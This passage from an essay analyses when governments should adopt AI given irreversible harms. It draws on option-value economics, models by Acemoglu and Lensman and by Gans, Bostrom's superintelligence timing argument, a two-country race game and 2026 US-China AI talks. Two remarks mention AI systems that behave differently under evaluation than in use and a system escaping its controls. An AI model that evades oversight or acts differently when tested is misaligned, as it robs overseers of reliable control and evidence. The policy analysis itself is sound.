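Taken alone, this figure favors going ahead because it is positive. But waiting a year would let the government find out which case holds and introduce the system only if it works. The lost year lowers the gain to 90, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

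If the failure costs only 20 to repair, introducing the system now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, and the government should not wait. Introducing it now and waiting are equally good when the repair costs 40.

The answer also depends on what the government learns during the year. If it learns nothing and still goes ahead, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12, which is less than the 20 from going ahead now. If it runs a test that detects a bad system with probability *s* and never rejects a good one, waiting is worth 12 + 60*s*. With a loss of 300, waiting is the better choice once *s* exceeds about 13%, so the test doesn't have to be very good. With a repair cost of 20 instead, even a perfect test does not justify the delay.

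In the original example, waiting beats immediate introduction by 52, because the information adds 60 and the later start subtracts 8. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how Dixit and Pindyck's option value relates to Arrow and Fisher's older version. Roughly, Arrow and Fisher's version counts only the 60, while Dixit and Pindyck's gives the 52. A government deciding whether to wait needs the 52, because it includes the loss from starting later.

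### A model in which time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They make five main assumptions:

- Every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. They call this a disaster.
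- The damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable system can do more harm.
- After a disaster, some of the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back.
- Society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors use the technology.

A sector should then adopt the technology when

*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *S*

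The left-hand side is this year's gain, which is output with the new technology minus output with the old. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector could not switch back. *S* is everything the sector would lose from then on if it could not switch back.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if there is one, and *η* is one half. The damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

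A better technology should take longer to spread because faster growth also increases the damage a trapped sector would suffer, and makes a short delay matter less compared with the much larger gains that come later. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. Where the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth should speed up adoption.

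The discount rate accounts for much of the difference between 40 and 60 years. At the paper's rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% is worth 71 today, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500. Two other assumptions lengthen the wait. The new technology starts no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing, and under the rule no sector adopts it for about 18 years at the lower growth rate. Learning is also very slow, since a year without a disaster lowers *μ* only from 20% to 19.2%.

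A government should therefore not treat the 40 years as advice. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Firms are not following such a path in any case. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

Their findings about firms depend less on these numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts the technology too soon. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors that could harm society most do not always bear that harm. A social media company, for example, might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax on AI use would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and keeping the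 technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a term that usually means a supervised trial, but their version temporarily bans the technology in some sectors.

### When people learn only by using AI

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds on the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning". The economist Joshua Gans drops this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, the more people use AI, the more likely they are to discover its harms. He argues that nobody can properly assess misinformation, disruption to schools or job losses without releasing the technology, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

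Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 each year. With a 40% chance of harm, each year is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so a planner who cannot learn anything should not adopt AI. If full use in the first year reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then stop, the second year is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average. The total is then 0.4, so the planner should adopt AI at once. Being able to learn and stop raises the highest acceptable chance of harm from a third to a half.

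The picture changes when the planner cannot stop. This table gives the effect of learning on first-period adoption, compared with a planner who has no way to learn:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using AI | Faster | Slower if the planner is optimistic about AI, faster if pessimistic |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower if the planner is optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

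Gans's objection is strong, but it does not determine how large the first step should be. In the earlier example with a permanent loss of 300, suppose the government learns nothing by waiting but can find out whether the system works from a trial with a tenth of the users. It then risks only a tenth of the loss, and the trial is worth 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8, far more than the 20 from introducing the system everywhere. If the trial has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, it is worth about 18, and the best choice is to start with 57% of the users, which is worth about 31.

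Which version applies depends on the harm. A hospital can learn from a thousand patients whether a tool misses one tumour in ten, but a trial with a thousand pupils cannot show how schools would change if every pupil in the country had a chatbot. Laboratory tests help with some rare dangers, as Cruise's simulations did, but AI systems sometimes behave differently in use than in controlled evaluations.

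Gans also assumes that the planner stops once harm appears, which the Australian government took years to do with Robodebt.

In practice the two sides differ less than their models do, because both leave room for starting where the possible harm is small. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, accepts that the unintended consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, and proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman say early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

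### What a country can undo

Clifford's "asymmetric bet", that underinvesting in AI is the greater risk, holds up fairly well for capacity. By Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning, a data centre is a risky thing to build early, because its owner cannot get the money back and the chips soon go out of date, but the loss cannot exceed the money spent. The bet also holds for uses that people can easily stop, though not by itself for systems that could cause lasting harm:

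| Commitment | What the country can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, chips and training | It can put most of them to other uses | Money spent on chips that lose their value |
| Drafting, search and stock control | It can return to the old method | Very little, if someone still knows the old method |
| Decisions on benefits, loans and jobs | It can pay refunds and decide again | Months without income, or a job that went to someone else |
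| Medical diagnosis and driving | It can correct the system for later users | Injuries and deaths |
| Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that let anyone run it) | Almost nothing, because copies remain | Whatever people do with the copies |

Premise 4 therefore holds for much everyday software but not for some of the uses that governments most want to promote, such as health care and public services. A strategy that makes a single cost-of-inaction claim for all of these uses needs a separate argument for those in the lower rows of the table.

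A system can also become harder to remove over time. A ministry that introduces an AI system and keeps its old process running can go back within a week. Three years later, after the experienced staff have left and the old software has stopped working, going back may take longer than introducing the system did.

Governments can spend money to keep a choice reversible, for instance by keeping a manual process running, writing an exit clause into the contract, and recording every automated decision so that officials can correct it later. In the example, cutting the permanent loss of 300 to a repair cost of 20 raises the value of introducing the system now from 20 to 76. The preparations are therefore worth up to 56 to a government that is going ahead anyway, and they need not delay the launch. Gans compares such investments in limiting harm, including cyber security and social security, to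 buying insurance.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if AI companies move abroad, and a fair comparison has to include them. In the example, introducing the system at once becomes the better choice only if waiting reduces the gain from 100 to below 25.

### Lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that waiting also does irreversible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation.

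Bostrom's simplest calculation concerns people alive today. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third.

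In Bostrom's model, when safety improves over time, some delay before launch is often best, usually a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He favours moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they can study the system itself. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing them and later if it keeps failing. This is option-value reasoning, and it makes tests valuable even to someone in a great hurry.

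In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic has pointed out that the simple formula would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because the average comes to 42 years. Most people would reject that exchange, which suggests that they care about more than average life expectancy. Bostrom also leaves out future generations. He notes his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

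A government cannot use the 170,000 daily deaths as the cost of delaying ordinary AI. Only the deaths that a particular system would prevent belong in the cost of inaction, and Bostrom himself notes that new treatments still have to pass long clinical trials. But his point applies on a smaller scale. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 400 lives a year if it works, and a three-month test would reliably show whether it does. If the tool is sound, the test costs 100 lives. If it has a hidden flaw that would cost 800 lives before anyone noticed, the test saves them. With a probability *p* of such a flaw, the test saves lives on average when

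*p* × 800 > (1 − *p*) × 100

Another three months of testing would save lives on balance only if *p*, the chance of a flaw, is above about 11%. If earlier trials have already reduced that chance to 5%, the delay would cause more deaths than the testing prevented. A health ministry that counts only the deaths its tests prevent, and not those caused by the delay, will test for too long.

### If rivals do not wait

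A country may accept all of this and still fear that waiting is pointless because its rivals will go ahead. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each either test their most advanced AI thoroughly or rush it into use. Each starts with a benefit of 10. A country that rushes alone gains 3 from its lead, and the other loses 3. Each country that rushes also causes expected harm of 2 to itself and 2 to the other. A's result comes first in each cell:

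| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A rushes** | 11, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each country gets 1 more by rushing than by testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 6, although each would get 10 if both tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If B rushed, A's caution would still spare each country a harm of 2, but A would lose more than that by falling behind.

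The conclusion depends on the numbers. If a country that rushes harms itself by 4 instead of 2, testing is the better choice whatever the other does. If a lead is worth only 1 but falling behind still means a loss of 3, each country should test if it expects the other to test and rush if it expects the other to rush. Reassurance could then be enough to keep both testing.

Repetition also helps, because a country that breaks an understanding gains 1 in the first round but loses 4 in every later round if the other stops testing in response. This deters cheating only if each country can see what the other is doing and there are later rounds. If one lead could decide the contest permanently, as the White House's language of a race for dominance implies, the threat of later losses no longer deters cheating.

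Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong supports the competition objection. The work might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers, and countries that suspect each other of cheating might come into conflict. These dangers are serious when a pause halts the most advanced research. When a hospital tests a scanner, the figure shown as 3 in the table is close to zero, and rushing only adds harm.

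### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

According to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in 2026 without signing anything. Officials then held a first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews'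 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

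The incident channel could reduce the harm that one country's failures do to the other, because a quick explanation might stop officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also help both countries learn, since if one reports that a system escaped its controls, the other can look for the same fault without suffering the failure itself. But the channel works only if governments report failures that embarrass them. The understanding on military decisions addresses one of the least reversible mistakes, an attack that no person chose. It limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it.

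None of these announcements commits either country to test a model before release, to slow down, or to let the other check what it is doing. They don't change what a country gains by leading or loses by falling behind, so a government that believed in September that it had to rush has little reason to think otherwise now. Regular meetings give each side a place to complain if the other breaks an understanding, but without some form of inspection neither can be sure when that has happened.
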